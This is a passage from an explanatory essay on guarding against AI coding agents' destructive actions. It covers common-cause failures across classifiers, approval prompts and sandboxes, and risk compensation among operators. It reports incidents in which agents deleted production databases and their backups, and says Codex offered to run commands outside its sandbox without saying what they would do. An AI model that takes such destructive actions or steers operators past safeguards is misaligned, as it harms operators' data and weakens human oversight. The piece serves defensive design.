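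Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which would have stopped this deletion whatever the agent did. Replit's *Data recovery* now offers 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the customer's plan. Restoring the database does not restore the code, or vice versa, so restoring only one may leave an app that doesn't match its data.

### What nobody can undo

If a stranger reads a password, the operator can replace it, which stops further use but doesn't retrieve anything the stranger has already copied. A message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it, and a correction to a published report may never reach the people who read the original. Getting a payment back usually requires the cooperation of the recipient or a bank.

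For such actions, the protection has to come beforehand, from a gate or limits on the possible loss. A key that expires in an hour and opens one project is much less useful to a thief than one that opens the whole account for years. An agent that makes purchases can have a card with a £50 limit. A report can go to one colleague a day before it goes to everyone.

### Why three layers can protect little better than two

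Suppose a dangerous action has to pass three layers, such as a classifier, an approval prompt and a sandbox, and each misses 10% of such actions. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%
```

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from one cause that defeats all three together. This is a common-cause failure. It lets through 1% of dangerous actions by itself, and each layer separately misses about another 9%:

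```
0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or about 1.1%
```

Out of 10,000 dangerous actions, about 107 now get through instead of 10. Further layers barely help:

| Layers | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Halving the shared part, to a twentieth of each layer's misses, lowers the three-layer miss rate from 1.07% to about 0.6%. Adding a fourth layer instead lowers it only to 1.01%. An operator who already has three safeguards should look for what they have in common before adding another.

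When several safeguards fail together, the common cause is often the person who set them up. An operator annoyed by refusals at 1 a.m. might mark a customer's folder as safe in the sandbox, in a hook and in the classifier's settings, making the same misjudgement three times.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a case in which an AI agent deleted the backups along with the data. Alexey Grigorev managed his websites with Terraform, a program that can create or destroy a whole set of servers. He forgot to give the agent the file that describes what already exists, so it created duplicates. When he supplied the file during the clean-up, the agent used Terraform to destroy everything listed in it. That removed two websites, 2.5 years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff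 restored the data within about a day.

Similarly, TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports the Railway customer's complaint that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway now delays their deletion too. A backup under a login the agent never uses would have avoided the problem in either case. Backups also need to be tested. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported second-hand that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season. The backup system had also failed, so editors had to start again from the raw footage. Grigorev now regularly tests whether he can restore his database.

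Safeguards can also fail together when related models write and check the work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may misread a vague request in the same way. The classifier never receives text planted to fool the agent, so that text can't fool it directly. Anthropic also scans what the agent reads for such text.

A single setting or click can also bypass several safeguards. The option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` disables every approval prompt in Claude Code. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex and the coding tool Cursor can offer to run it outside. In the tests with hidden damage, Codex made this offer every time, without indicating what the command would do. If a tired operator can get past both an approval prompt and a sandbox with the same click, the two count as one layer. The original version of Claude Cowork avoided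 this by running the whole agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), with nothing outside it that could grant an exception.

### Whether protection makes people careless

An operator with a sandbox may give the agent riskier jobs, and one with an undo button may stop reading the agent's output. Road safety researchers call this risk compensation, where people offset some of a safeguard's protection by taking more risk. It seems that no one has tested this directly on people who supervise agents, so the evidence is indirect.

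Some of the evidence supports the worry. People missed more prescribing errors with faulty software than with no software, and Yan's participants approved more overreach if they had written standing rules. Anthropic reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users.

But those experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so they may have shifted their attention to a different stage rather than reduced it. They also chose to keep using the tool, so their behavior is weak evidence of how protection changes a given person. The hospital evidence on the overall effect is more encouraging, since errors fell when alerts were correct and after hospitals introduced barcode scanning.

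If a sandbox prevents 80% of the harm from dangerous commands, an operator who became more careless would have to let through five times as many to cancel the benefit. Anthropic's paid testers already approved about 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, so they could not approve five times as many. For operators who read that little, containment has almost no downside.

Snapshots can restore files but can't recall a sent email. An operator who gets used to clicking Allow because files can always be restored may do the same when the agent asks to send a message. Requests for irreversible actions should therefore look different from other requests and require a different response, such as typing the recipient's name.
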